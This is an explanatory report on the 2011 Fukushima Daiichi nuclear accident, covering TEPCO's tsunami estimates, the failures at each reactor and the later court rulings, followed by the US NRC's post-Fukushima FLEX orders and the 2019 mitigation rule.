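The Fukushima Daiichi plant stands on Japan's Pacific coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) brought its six boiling-water reactors into service in the 1970s. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded parts of the site to a height of 15.5 meters, compared with the tsunami height of 3.1 meters in the plant's license.

### A design height from one harbor

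TEPCO took the plant's original design-basis tsunami height of 3.1 meters from a tide record at Onahama Port, 50 kilometers south of the site. The water there reached that level in 1960, when a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, sent a tsunami across the Pacific, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Engineers measured heights at the plant from the port's reference level, which is about 0.7 meters below mean sea level.

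TEPCO added no margin to the historical tsunami record. Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s, but the IAEA explains that they usually allowed for the shortness of the records by assuming an earthquake stronger than any recorded and placing it at the point closest to the site. TEPCO did neither for tsunamis. The local history looked reassuring because recorded tsunamis at the site had been only a few meters high, although one had reached about 38 meters farther north. There was also no record of a large earthquake in the nearest part of the Japan Trench, the offshore zone where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. This gap could mean that large earthquakes did not happen there, or only that they were too infrequent to appear in the few centuries of good records.

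The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 meters high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 meters of it and built Units 1 to 4 at 10 meters and Units 5 and 6 at 13 meters. The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at only 4 meters. The lower site gave the buildings a firmer foundation and made it easier to unload heavy equipment from ships, but according to the IAEA, TEPCO lowered it mainly to reduce the cost of pumping cooling water uphill for decades.

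The reactor buildings stood almost seven meters above the estimated tsunami height. If that estimate was badly wrong, the plant was exposed to a cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase in a hazard suddenly makes the consequences much worse. Water that stopped just short of 10 meters would leave the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 dry, while slightly higher water could run into basements full of electrical equipment.

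### Higher estimates, same license

TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami hazard between 1966 and 2002. It then produced a series of new estimates:

| Year | Basis | Height at the site (meters) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record from the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 | Became the licensed value |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps or their motors |
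| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5 | Judged no change necessary |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the trench opposite the plant | 8.4–10.2 at the reactors, up to 15.7 elsewhere on the site | Further study |
| 2008–09 | Reconstruction of the Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Further study |
| 2009 | 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps or their motors |

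The civil engineers' method started from a standard set of earthquake sources based on historical tsunamis. Analysts varied the position, depth and angle of each fault, simulated the waves and used the worst result. In 2002 TEPCO ran 145 simulations, and the highest wave came from a version of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima. The method was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty about known sources, but the standard set did not include the part of the trench facing the plant, so running more simulations from that set would not have shown what an earthquake there would do.

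None of these estimates changed the license, which still gave 3.1 meters in 2011. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew of TEPCO's revisions but had not requested them, and TEPCO did not formally submit them for review. The 2002 estimate was almost twice the licensed height and was based on an earthquake close to Japan instead of one in Chile. NISA should have seen this as a strong reason to look more closely. According to Japanese reports cited by the IAEA, NISA had no authority to impose new requirements on a licensed plant or to change its design basis. In the United States, the NRC could do both under its backfit rule, although the rule set hurdles.

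### What TEPCO knew about larger tsunamis

In 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion proposed that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including opposite the plant. But in 2007 the Cabinet Office's Central Disaster Management Council decided not to plan for one off Fukushima, because it was unclear whether planners could assume a source where no earthquake had previously occurred.

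TEPCO also tried a probabilistic method, and presented the results at a conference in July 2006. It estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 meters at the site once every 100,000 to one million years, but it regarded the study as a test of the method and did not treat the result as the real frequency. Even the higher frequency is only a tenth of the NRC's limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, so a regulator who trusted it might well have decided that the tsunami hazard was acceptable. Analysts had very little evidence for such an estimate, and it depended heavily on how they treated the disputed part of the trench.

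In 2008 TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami could reach at the site if the government body was right. The body's proposal had no detailed fault model, so TEPCO took a model of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake of 1896, which had caused the 38-meter tsunami in the north, and moved it to the area off Fukushima. The calculated height was 8.4 to 9.3 meters in front of Units 1 to 4, below the level of the main buildings, and 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 meters. The well-known figure of 15.7 meters was therefore a maximum for one part of the site, but it was still a serious warning because water that came ashore there could spread across the same level ground to the reactors.

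The other warning was geological. The Jogan earthquake of 869 sent a tsunami far inland, and researchers reconstructed it from the sediment it left. Using a 2008 model of a magnitude 8.4 earthquake, TEPCO calculated waves of 8.7 to 9.2 meters at the plant, too low to reach the main buildings. TEPCO also drilled five boreholes along the coast and found tsunami deposits in the two north of the site but none in the three south of it. It considered the results partly inconsistent with the model and wanted more surveys.

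Even the Jogan estimate should have caused concern about the seawater pumps, because a wave of 8.7 meters would have covered pumps standing at 4 meters. Ten of the plant's 13 emergency generators relied on seawater for cooling, so they would probably have stopped. However, the main electrical rooms would have stayed dry, and the three air-cooled generators could have kept running. Such a flood would have caused a serious emergency, but probably a much milder one than the 2011 accident.

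TEPCO had several reasons for waiting. No earthquake of about magnitude 8 had been recorded off Fukushima, and the whole industry accepted the civil engineers' method as the standard. The disaster council and the prefectures had also left out this source. Most Japanese seismologists did not believe the trench could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, and the evidence on Jogan was incomplete.

These were fair reasons to doubt the higher estimates, though the argument about magnitude 9 was less relevant than it seems, because TEPCO had estimated 15.7 meters for an earthquake of magnitude 8.3. The IAEA also questions the seismologists' view, because earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska had happened in the 1960s in similar settings around the Pacific, and international practice was to use such comparisons where local records were short. TEPCO had used the Chilean earthquake to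 set its design height, but had not considered that the trench near the plant might produce a similar one.

In 2006 NISA told plants to recheck their earthquake safety, but the tsunami part of that work was not due until 2016. Japanese utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2009 to review the tsunami sources in its assessment method, and TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010. TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher estimates while these studies continued.

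### The loss of power on March 11

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and broke a section of the Earth's crust about 500 kilometers long and 200 kilometers wide. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for maintenance.

Seven power lines connected the plant to the grid. One was already out of service for maintenance, and the earthquake disabled the other six. Six of the seven ran from the same substation and some shared pylons, so the lines were far from independent. A single collapsed pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6. Twelve of the 13 emergency generators then started as designed, and the other was out of service for inspection.

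The shaking at Units 2, 3 and 5 was up to a quarter stronger in one direction than the revised design values, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. Japanese designers had calculated earthquake loads by several methods and used the most demanding result. This gave the buildings a generous margin against earthquakes, but the plant had no similar margin against flooding.

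The largest wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. It submerged the seawater pumps, which carried heat from the plant to the sea and cooled most of the generators. Water also flooded the turbine building basements, which held most of the generators for Units 1 to 5. Two air-cooled generators serving Units 2 and 4 stayed dry on the ground floor of another building, but they could not supply power because their switchboards in the basement had flooded.

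The damage to the switchgear, which directs power to pumps and other equipment, was especially serious. Every main switchboard in Units 1 to 5 got wet and stopped working. Even if engineers had restored grid power within an hour, they could not have delivered it through these boards.

Blackout rules generally assumed that batteries would keep instruments and controls working. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the batteries and their distribution panels were also in basements, and the flood disabled them. Operators in dark control rooms could no longer see the pressure or water level in the reactors, so they connected car batteries to restore a few instruments at a time. Some of the readings were probably wrong. The gauges measured the water level in the reactor by comparison with a column of water in a pipe, and as that column boiled away, they showed more water than there was. Operators at Three Mile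 Island also had to rely on a misleading water level.

### How cooling failed at three reactors

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in tanks of water, condensed and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The two tanks held enough water for about ten hours of cooling. The condensers started automatically at 2:52 p.m., and operators opened and closed valves to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. They had just closed some of the valves when the tsunami hit, and without power they could not reopen them.

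The valves' control circuits made the problem worse. They needed battery power to detect a broken pipe, so designers had made them signal the valves to close if that power was lost. This would have helped keep radioactive material inside the containment after a pipe break, but during the blackout it hindered the one system that could have cooled the core without electricity. Later analyses indicate that the fuel began to overheat and suffer damage that evening.

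The staff's remaining option was to pump in water with fire trucks, using connections TEPCO had installed after a 2007 earthquake at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. But fire pumps can inject water only when reactor pressure is low, so operators had to open the reactor's relief valves, which required battery power and compressed nitrogen. They also had to vent the containment. By the time they got water into Unit 1, the fuel was already severely damaged. Hydrogen from the reaction between cladding and steam leaked into the reactor building and exploded on March 12.

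At Unit 3, the batteries were higher up and survived, so operators still had instruments and some control. A pump driven by the reactor's steam supplied water for about 20 hours. When it stopped, a larger steam-driven pump started automatically and ran for about 14 hours, until operators shut it down because they feared it was about to fail. The fire trucks then could not inject much water against the pressure in the reactor, and the core overheated. Hydrogen exploded in the Unit 3 building on March 14.

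Unit 2 lost its batteries, but its steam-driven pump happened to be running when the tsunami arrived and continued for about three days with nobody able to control it. The IAEA believes the reactor filled until water entered the steam line and slowed the pump, which kept the water level roughly steady. Seawater in the basement probably helped by cooling the ring-shaped tank that received the reactor's steam. When the pump failed, operators could not lower the reactor's pressure in time to save the core, and they never managed to vent the containment. On March 15, workers heard an explosion, and the pressure in the ring-shaped tank dropped.

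Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its building exploded on March 15 because hydrogen had entered from Unit 3 through shared systems. Operators did not know this and feared that the used fuel in Unit 4's storage pool was overheating. They diverted people and equipment to the pool, although the fuel was in no immediate danger.

Nitrogen kept the hydrogen from burning inside the containments of Units 1 to 3, but the surrounding buildings were full of air. All three containments eventually failed, after hours or days at temperatures and pressures far beyond their design limits. They still held back some of the radioactive material, but the releases led the authorities to evacuate more than 100,000 people.

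Part of the sequence is still disputed. The investigation for Japan's parliament said the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and WISE International, an antinuclear group, reported in 2012 that evidence of severe early damage was "mounting". The IAEA later concluded that no pipe had broken badly enough to affect the accident. It also found that the Unit 1 generators had stopped immediately after the seawater pumps failed, which points to the tsunami as the cause. These findings are fairly strong evidence against a major role for the earthquake, apart from its effect on the power lines.

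### Why Units 5 and 6 survived

Units 5 and 6 stood three meters higher than the others, but they also flooded, and four of their five generators failed. The fifth, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and stood on the ground floor of its own building. Three main switchboards in the Unit 6 reactor building also stayed dry, so the generator could still power the pumps. Staff later ran cables from Unit 6 to supply Unit 5.

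TEPCO had added this generator, along with the two air-cooled ones for Units 2 and 4, in the 1990s to guard against severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the existing seawater system had no spare capacity. Air cooling also gave the plant some protection against flooding, but at Units 2 and 4 this protection was incomplete because the switchboards remained in the basement.

The operators also had more time. Both reactors had been shut down before the earthquake, so their fuel produced much less decay heat than the fuel in Units 1 to 3. Their batteries also still worked, so the operators could read the instruments. They brought both reactors to a stable, cool state on March 20.

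### Four assumptions that failed together

The flood height was the most obvious wrong assumption, but three others turned the flood into a triple meltdown. One was that backup power supplies would fail independently. The design met the single-failure criterion because each reactor had at least two generators. If the seven generators available to Units 1 to 4 had failed independently, each at the NRC guidance limit of one in 20 attempts, all seven would have failed together about once in 1.3 billion attempts. The flood disabled all seven at nearly the same time. The IAEA found that the design formally complied with its requirements for emergency power, but that nobody had adequately studied common-cause failures.

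Japan's safety authorities also assumed that blackouts would be short. A 1990 design guide did not require plants to prepare for a long loss of AC power, because the authorities expected workers to repair the power lines or the emergency supply. The American blackout rule was based on much the same expectation. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake damaged the grid, and the tsunami destroyed the equipment needed to distribute power from any source.

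The last assumption was that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time. Safety studies often counted equipment shared between reactors as an extra layer of protection, because operators could use an undamaged reactor's equipment to support a damaged one. In 2011 three reactors needed the same people, fire trucks and batteries, and each explosion made work at the other reactors harder. TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover this. The earthquake and tsunami had damaged roads and other infrastructure that outside help depended on.

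An error in the tsunami estimate could weaken every later safety judgment. A low enough flood estimate made basements seem acceptable places for generators and switchgear. If the generators seemed reliable, a long blackout seemed very unlikely, and there was little reason to prepare for one at several reactors.

### Other plants on the same coast

The tsunami also reached three nearby plants, where operators shut down all the running reactors safely:

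| Plant | Main ground level (meters) | First design height | Highest estimate adopted before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 and 13 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 13.1, with flooding to 15.5 |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 9.1, with flooding to 14.5 |
| Onagawa | 14.8 | 2–3 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Tokai No. 2 | 8.9 | None | 5.7 | 5.4 |

(The reference levels differ slightly between plants.)

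Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant is about 120 kilometers north of Fukushima Daiichi. Its first design tsunami height, set in 1970 from the same kind of historical survey, was even lower than Fukushima Daiichi's. However, the company built the main part of the plant at 14.8 meters, on a coast whose narrow inlets can greatly amplify tsunamis. This left much more room for error than TEPCO had left at Fukushima Daiichi. Tsunami estimates for Onagawa rose to 9.1 meters in 1987 and 13.6 meters in 2002, both still below the plant's ground level. The 2011 tsunami was slightly higher than the last estimate, but the main buildings stood above it.

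Tokai No. 2 shows the value of acting on a modest increase in a tsunami estimate. In 2007 its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, recalculated the tsunami height using the local prefecture's disaster plan. The estimate rose from 4.9 to 5.7 meters, and the company decided to build a 7-meter wall around the emergency seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 meters there, between the two estimates. TEPCO used the same plan for Fukushima Daiichi but got a figure below its existing estimate, so it made no changes.

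The wave was four meters lower at Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 10 kilometers from Daiichi. TEPCO had also made buildings at Daini watertight after 2002. Daini fared better partly because of better decisions and partly because of luck in where the highest waves landed.

### Unimagined, dismissed or still under study

The term "beyond design basis" covers hazards that experts understood to very different degrees before 2011, including some that nobody seems to have considered. For example, the 2011 earthquake was so large that different parts of the fault generated separate groups of waves, some of which reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and combined into a much higher tsunami. The IAEA reports that nobody had realized this was possible. A regulator cannot list such an event in advance, but it can require equipment and training that would help after many kinds of damage,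 as the NRC did in its 2002 order on the loss of large areas of a plant.

Officials knew about other hazards but had dismissed them as too unlikely. The disaster council knew about the proposed earthquake scenario off Fukushima and decided not to plan for it. Regulators also knew that a long blackout was possible. The best protection against such errors is to review the original judgment regularly, preferably with outside experts who do not share the same assumptions. Japan did not require such a review of all the hazards at a site. The IAEA believes that an international team would have recommended methods more cautious than the Japanese standard.

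TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the ground around Units 1 to 4, but by 2011 it was still deciding whether to accept the result. Meanwhile, the reactors ran for nearly three years with protection based on the lower estimates. Experts may take years to resolve a disagreement about earthquakes, and a plant is exposed to the hazard throughout that time. Temporary protection would have made sense even if TEPCO thought the higher estimate was probably wrong, especially measures such as watertight doors or spare batteries on high ground, which would also be useful in other floods.

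### The dispute over foreseeability

TEPCO first said that the tsunami had exceeded anything it could reasonably have expected. This claim is much easier to defend for the full size of the earthquake, which almost no Japanese seismologist had predicted, than for the height of the flood, which was similar to what the company itself had calculated. In October 2012 a reform group within TEPCO accepted that the company could have prepared better.

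The commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, to investigate the accident gave the harshest official judgment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the company had come to dominate its regulator. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It attributed the poor decisions mainly to the organizations and the regulatory system, and much less to any individual's competence.

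The government's own committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, put more weight on a shared belief that a severe accident would not happen in Japan (*Executive Summary of the Final Report*, 2012). It recommended preparing for disasters with very serious consequences even when their estimated probability was low. That advice addresses the main weakness of the design-basis approach, but it does not include a way to choose which of the many unlikely disasters to spend money on first.

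In *Fukushima Could Have Been Prevented*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) argued that TEPCO and NISA could have avoided the accident by following international standards and best practice. PreventionWeb's summary of their longer, more detailed paper, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, mentions Japan's insufficient analysis of past tsunamis and poor preparation for power failures, and notes that European countries had strengthened their plants after a flood at a French plant in 1999. The argument is persuasive because it does not depend on predicting a magnitude 9 earthquake. Engineers only had to ask what would happen if water entered the basements for any reason.

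The IAEA reached a similar view in 2015. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote in his report that a major factor in the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". The agency found that a cautious assessment using all the available evidence would have predicted a tsunami close to the actual height. It did not try to decide who was legally responsible. Its experts already knew the tsunami's height, which makes it easier to see which earlier estimates deserved attention.

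Japanese courts have mostly been more sympathetic to the people who made the decisions. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). The majority reasoned that ordering protection based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. The ruling addressed whether a seawall would have worked and left open whether officials should have foreseen a dangerous flood. It also gave little weight to watertight rooms and other measures that would have worked regardless of the wave's direction.

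A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on June 6, 2025. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the High Court found the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. In March 2025, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal negligence charges.

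TEPCO has repeatedly had to compensate evacuees. On January 22, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits, leaving in place earlier rulings that TEPCO must pay and the government need not. In October 2026, the Sendai High Court ruled in another case, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO must again pay damages. These awards are weak evidence that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for accident damage even when they are not at fault.

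## Mitigation strategies in the United States, 2011–2019

Twelve days after the March 2011 tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, the NRC's chairman ordered a review of whether American reactor rules needed to change. The Near-Term Task Force, a group of six senior officials, concluded that July that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the country's plants could keep running. It nevertheless made 12 recommendations, including better protection against floods and earthquakes and preparation for long blackouts at several reactors at once.

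### The Task Force's first recommendation

The Task Force's most ambitious recommendation concerned the "patchwork" of separate regulations and voluntary measures that the NRC had built up one problem at a time. It also considered the phrase "beyond design basis" vague and often misunderstood. Only some events with that label had binding requirements that affected a plant's design.

Recommendation 1 was to gather these requirements into one part of the regulations, called the "extended design basis", with its own quality standards. Analysts would use PRA to sort events by frequency. More frequent events would stay in the design basis under its strict standards, and rarer but still important ones would go into the new category.

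The new category would not by itself add or remove any requirement. The commissioners could use it for new requirements and for old ones that no longer seemed to need the strictest treatment. Miller and colleagues gave the example of the largest pipe breaks, which the NRC was then considering moving out of the full design basis. They also wanted the NRC to treat the category as essential to adequate protection, so cost would matter much less in deciding what belonged in it.

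### How the commissioners voted

NRC staff worked on the more urgent recommendations first. When they returned to this one in 2013, in a paper called SECY-13-0132, they proposed much less than the Task Force had wanted. They argued that extensive changes "will not substantively improve nuclear safety" and could take people away from more useful work, especially since plants were already adding equipment for long blackouts. They suggested three smaller steps instead. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) contains the views of all five commissioners:

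| Commissioner | New category, for future rules only | Policy statement on defense in depth | Closer oversight of voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macfarlane (chairman) | Move to a longer-term project | Move to a longer-term project | Yes |
| Svinicki | No | No | No |
| Apostolakis | Not as proposed; reconsider later | Move to a longer-term project | Yes |
| Magwood | No | Wait for a longer-term project | Only a check of existing measures |
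| Ostendorff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

George Apostolakis, a specialist in probabilistic risk assessment, thought the staff had proposed far too little. They wanted to create a category without explaining how to decide which events belonged in it. Existing programs had found some important events, but he thought a more systematic search would find others. He also wanted studies of individual plants, because even sister reactors could have different weaknesses, as earlier studies of Indian Point 2 and 3 had shown. The staff had dismissed such studies as too expensive without a rigorous analysis, and they seemed to have counted the cost of work owners were already doing for other reasons.

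Allison Macfarlane worried that a category that applied only to future rules would not address the weaknesses the Task Force had found in the rules for existing plants.

The industry also wanted the NRC to use risk studies of individual plants, partly because it hoped to get rid of some requirements. Roy Linthicum of Exelon, who chaired a reactor owners' committee on risk, told the commissioners that the staff's version would add regulation without easing rules that did little for safety. Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, thought people could argue about the definition of defense in depth for a very long time.

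Kristine Svinicki opposed all three steps. She pointed out that the staff believed the public would remain adequately protected if the commissioners did nothing. She doubted the staff's claim that the changes would be cheap, because some earlier NRC cost estimates had been too low by orders of magnitude. She also objected that the staff would set up the new category through internal guidance, without the public process that a regulation requires. William Magwood called such a category "pointless, extraneous, and confusing", since plants were already preparing for a broad range of events of no particular size.

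William Ostendorff supported the staff's proposals because the NRC had struggled to decide what quality standards to apply to the new blackout equipment, and he thought general guidance would have made that decision easier.

Only Ostendorff favored creating the category as proposed, so the proposal did not go ahead. The other supporters of some kind of reform preferred to return to the subject in a longer-term project on risk management. The NRC had ordered major improvements within a year of Fukushima, which gave opponents good evidence that the existing system could respond to an accident. It was much weaker evidence that the system could find the next serious weakness before an accident exposed it, which was the Task Force's main concern.

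### An order that starts from lost functions

The Task Force's plan for long blackouts had three stages. Each plant would have to cope for at least 8 hours with permanently installed equipment and for at least 72 hours with portable equipment kept on site. Equipment from elsewhere would have to arrive before the 72 hours ended, even if a disaster had damaged the roads.

Miller and colleagues wanted plants to keep this equipment in watertight rooms or about 5 to 6 meters above the design flood level. They saw less need for extra protection against earthquakes, because plant equipment typically survives about twice the shaking in its design basis. Flooding, however, has a cliff-edge effect, in which a small rise in water level can cause a large increase in damage. At Units 5 and 6 of Fukushima Daiichi, about a meter of water on the site disabled most of the emergency power.

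In December 2011, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed a more flexible approach called FLEX, based on portable pumps, generators and hoses. After public meetings, the NRC shifted to a performance-based requirement, which it issued as order EA-12-049 on March 12, 2012. The NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) requires a plant to be able to cool the fuel in its reactors and storage pools, and protect its containments, after losing both all AC power and normal access to the ultimate heat sink, the river, lake, sea or other reservoir that takes away the plant's heat.

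Owners must assume that every reactor on the site loses power and its heat sink at once. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they must also plan without expecting either to return. The order does not specify a cause, so an owner cannot avoid the requirement by showing that a particular flood or earthquake is too unlikely.

The guidance for the 1988 blackout rule covered high winds and heavy snow but not earthquakes or floods, and it did not address other damage to the plant from the event that caused the blackout. The strategies ordered in 2002 for fires and explosions were more like FLEX, but they covered only one damaged reactor.

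The NRC issued the new order as necessary for adequate protection, which exempted it from the cost test. Owners of operating plants had to submit plans by February 2013 and finish the work within two refueling cycles after submitting them or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

### Three phases at a pressurized-water reactor

The order does not set times for the three phases. Each owner calculates how long its batteries and water will last and has to act before they run out. The times below are typical of a pressurized-water reactor.

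In the first phase, operators use installed equipment. The reactor shuts down, and a steam-driven pump sends water from a storage tank to the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it. Operators release the steam into the air, which removes the decay heat but uses up the water. The pump does not need AC power, but the instruments and some valves depend on batteries.

Within about an hour, the operators have to recognize that power will not return soon. They then begin load-shedding, switching off everything on the batteries that they can do without. A battery that would last 4 hours at full load can last about 12 if they cut the load to a third. Waiting too long wastes charge that they cannot replace until a generator arrives.

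Over the next few hours, operators lower the pressure in the steam generators, which cools the reactor. This slows leakage through the seals of the main coolant pumps, which have lost their normal cooling. It also prepares for the second phase, because most portable pumps cannot push water into a steam generator at its normal pressure.

The second phase often begins after 6 to 12 hours, although workers start moving equipment earlier and may first have to clear debris. They tow a diesel generator into place and run cables from it to the plant's electrical system to recharge the batteries. Other workers lay hoses from a portable pump, which can refill the storage tank or replace the steam-driven pump if that fails. They also pump water containing boron into the reactor to replace what has leaked out. The boron absorbs neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction from restarting as the reactor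 cools.

A few hours after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 30, enough to boil roughly 45 tonnes of water an hour, and its heat output keeps falling. A pump delivering 200 gallons a minute can replace that water, and an ordinary fire engine can pump several times as much. The harder task is getting the pump into place, with fuel, a water source and an undamaged connection, before the earlier supplies run out.

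In the third phase, which usually begins after about 24 hours, equipment arrives from one of two national centers, in Memphis and Phoenix. The centers hold larger generators and pumps, as well as water treatment equipment, and can send them by road or helicopter. This equipment is meant to keep the fuel cool for as long as necessary, even if the plant's own equipment is beyond repair.

Commenters on the later rule disagreed about whether the plan should depend on batteries. The flood at Fukushima Daiichi had disabled the batteries at three reactors, and some commenters wanted plants to assume the same loss. Industry commenters wanted plants to be able to count on batteries. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), owners may assume working batteries when they calculate the times, but they also need a backup plan in case the batteries fail. Workers would then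 operate the steam-driven pump by hand and read important instruments with portable meters. A simple meter cannot read every type of sensor, so the operators would know less about the reactor.

### Spares, storage pools and vents

Under the industry's guidance, a site keeps one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors, so a site with two reactors has three sets. Owners can store the sets in a building that can withstand the site's hazards or far enough apart that one event is unlikely to destroy them all. Plants also have alternative connection points for pumps and generators, in case the usual ones are damaged, as the switchboards were at Fukushima Daiichi.

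On the same day as the FLEX order, the NRC required instruments that reliably measure the water level in used fuel pools. Such instruments might have spared the operators at Fukushima Daiichi needless work on the Unit 4 pool. In June 2013, the NRC ordered owners of boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment to install vents that would work during a severe accident.

### Higher estimates of floods and earthquakes

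In March 2012, the NRC also told owners to recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites. Standards for American plants varied with the plants' age. According to Miller and colleagues, every reactor then running was on a site chosen before the NRC completed its 1977 guidance on floods, and the agency had never finished a planned section on tsunamis. Even its review of older plants in the late 1970s and early 1980s came before satellite imaging and Doppler radar were available.

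Thirty-three plants had to carry out detailed risk studies because their new earthquake estimates exceeded the design basis, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that about two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. At Palisades in Michigan, it said, the new flood level for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level.

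The results are good evidence that the original estimates were unreliable, but they do not mean that two-thirds of the plants would melt down in a flood. Water a few centimeters deep around a sealed door may be harmless, and an owner with several days' warning of a river flood can put up barriers. Still, even a small excess is worth checking because of the cliff-edge effect. NRC staff noted that earlier reviews of existing plants had already sometimes found hazards above the design basis.

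The NRC and its critics disagreed about how to respond when a recalculated flood hazard exceeded a plant's design basis. The recalculations used the NRC's methods for proposed plants, which provide a safety margin through cautious assumptions instead of adding a fixed height to the result. A higher result could therefore reflect greater danger or just more caution. In March 2015, the commissioners told the staff to make the flood assessments more realistic by removing unnecessary caution and looking for places where there was too little. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the Task Force had recommended recalculating the hazards and then upgrading plants where necessary, and that the NRC had done only the first.

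### The 2019 rule

The NRC had always intended to replace its orders with a permanent regulation. It published a proposal in November 2015, and its staff completed a draft final rule in December 2016. The commissioners approved a much shorter version by three votes to two on January 24, 2019. That version took effect in September as Section 50.155 and was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*.

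The rule requires plants to maintain the FLEX strategies, the equipment and training needed to carry them out, and the pool instruments. It also includes the 2002 strategies for large fires and explosions. Plants must document changes to their arrangements. The rule does not include guidelines for managing a core melt, one of the voluntary measures that had concerned the Task Force.

The majority removed several requirements that had appeared in the proposal. The NRC gave these reasons for the main ones:

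| Requirement removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Account for the new flood and earthquake estimates | Not necessary for adequate protection at every plant; the NRC could require changes at individual plants |
| Have enough staff and working communications | Only supports the main requirement, and a separate rule could discourage plans that need fewer people |
| Estimate doses from several damaged reactors and pools at once | Such accidents are rare, and owners had already installed the software voluntarily |
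| Hold drills or exercises | Not in the original orders; guidance already covers them |

The majority relied on the backfit rule. They reasoned that the 2012 order already provided adequate protection and that nothing learned since had changed that. Any addition therefore had to improve safety substantially at a justifiable cost, and they kept only the provisions that the staff's analysis had shown would do so. An industry commenter had made a similar argument about the dose estimates, and the NRC agreed that its original justification had been insufficient.

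The dispute was mostly about the new hazard estimates. The final rule requires owners to give FLEX equipment "reasonable protection" against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's design basis. If a plant was designed for a 5-meter flood and its new estimate is 7 meters, portable pumps placed at 6 meters meet the rule, but the newly estimated flood could disable them along with the permanent equipment they are supposed to replace. The Task Force had warned in 2011 that the margin in the design flood was too small for blackout equipment.

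Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, accused the majority of deciding to "gut this key post-Fukushima safety rule". He considered the missing requirements necessary for adequate protection. Stephen Burns was most concerned about the hazard estimates, because he thought the Fukushima accident had happened when TEPCO and its regulator failed to act on new knowledge of the flood hazard. He also thought the majority had undermined the NRC's earlier position. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the result an "inadequate" status quo.

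Svinicki, by then the NRC's chairman, and her two colleagues in the majority replied that the agency's work since 2011 had already made plants safer and that studies of individual sites were continuing. Maria Korsnick, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, told Power Magazine that owners had added more than $4 billion of equipment to protect against events beyond the design basis. Industry commenters also wanted to choose how to deal with a higher hazard, such as by moving a plant's pumps or changing its strategy so that it didn't need them during the flood.

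Letting owners choose their method is a good reason not to prescribe a storage height, but a much weaker reason to omit the new hazard from the rule. The NRC could have required owners to prepare for that hazard and still let them decide how. The majority's other point, that some plants have enough margin and need no changes, is more persuasive. But under its approach, protection at the remaining plants depends on the NRC studying each one and then being willing to order improvements.

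Cost probably does not explain much of the disagreement. The NRC estimated that the final rule would cost about $110,000 per site, mostly for paperwork and procedure changes, compared with about $1.7 million for the proposed rule. Across about 65 sites, the difference is roughly $100 million, or less than 3% of what Korsnick said the industry had spent.

### How well FLEX would work

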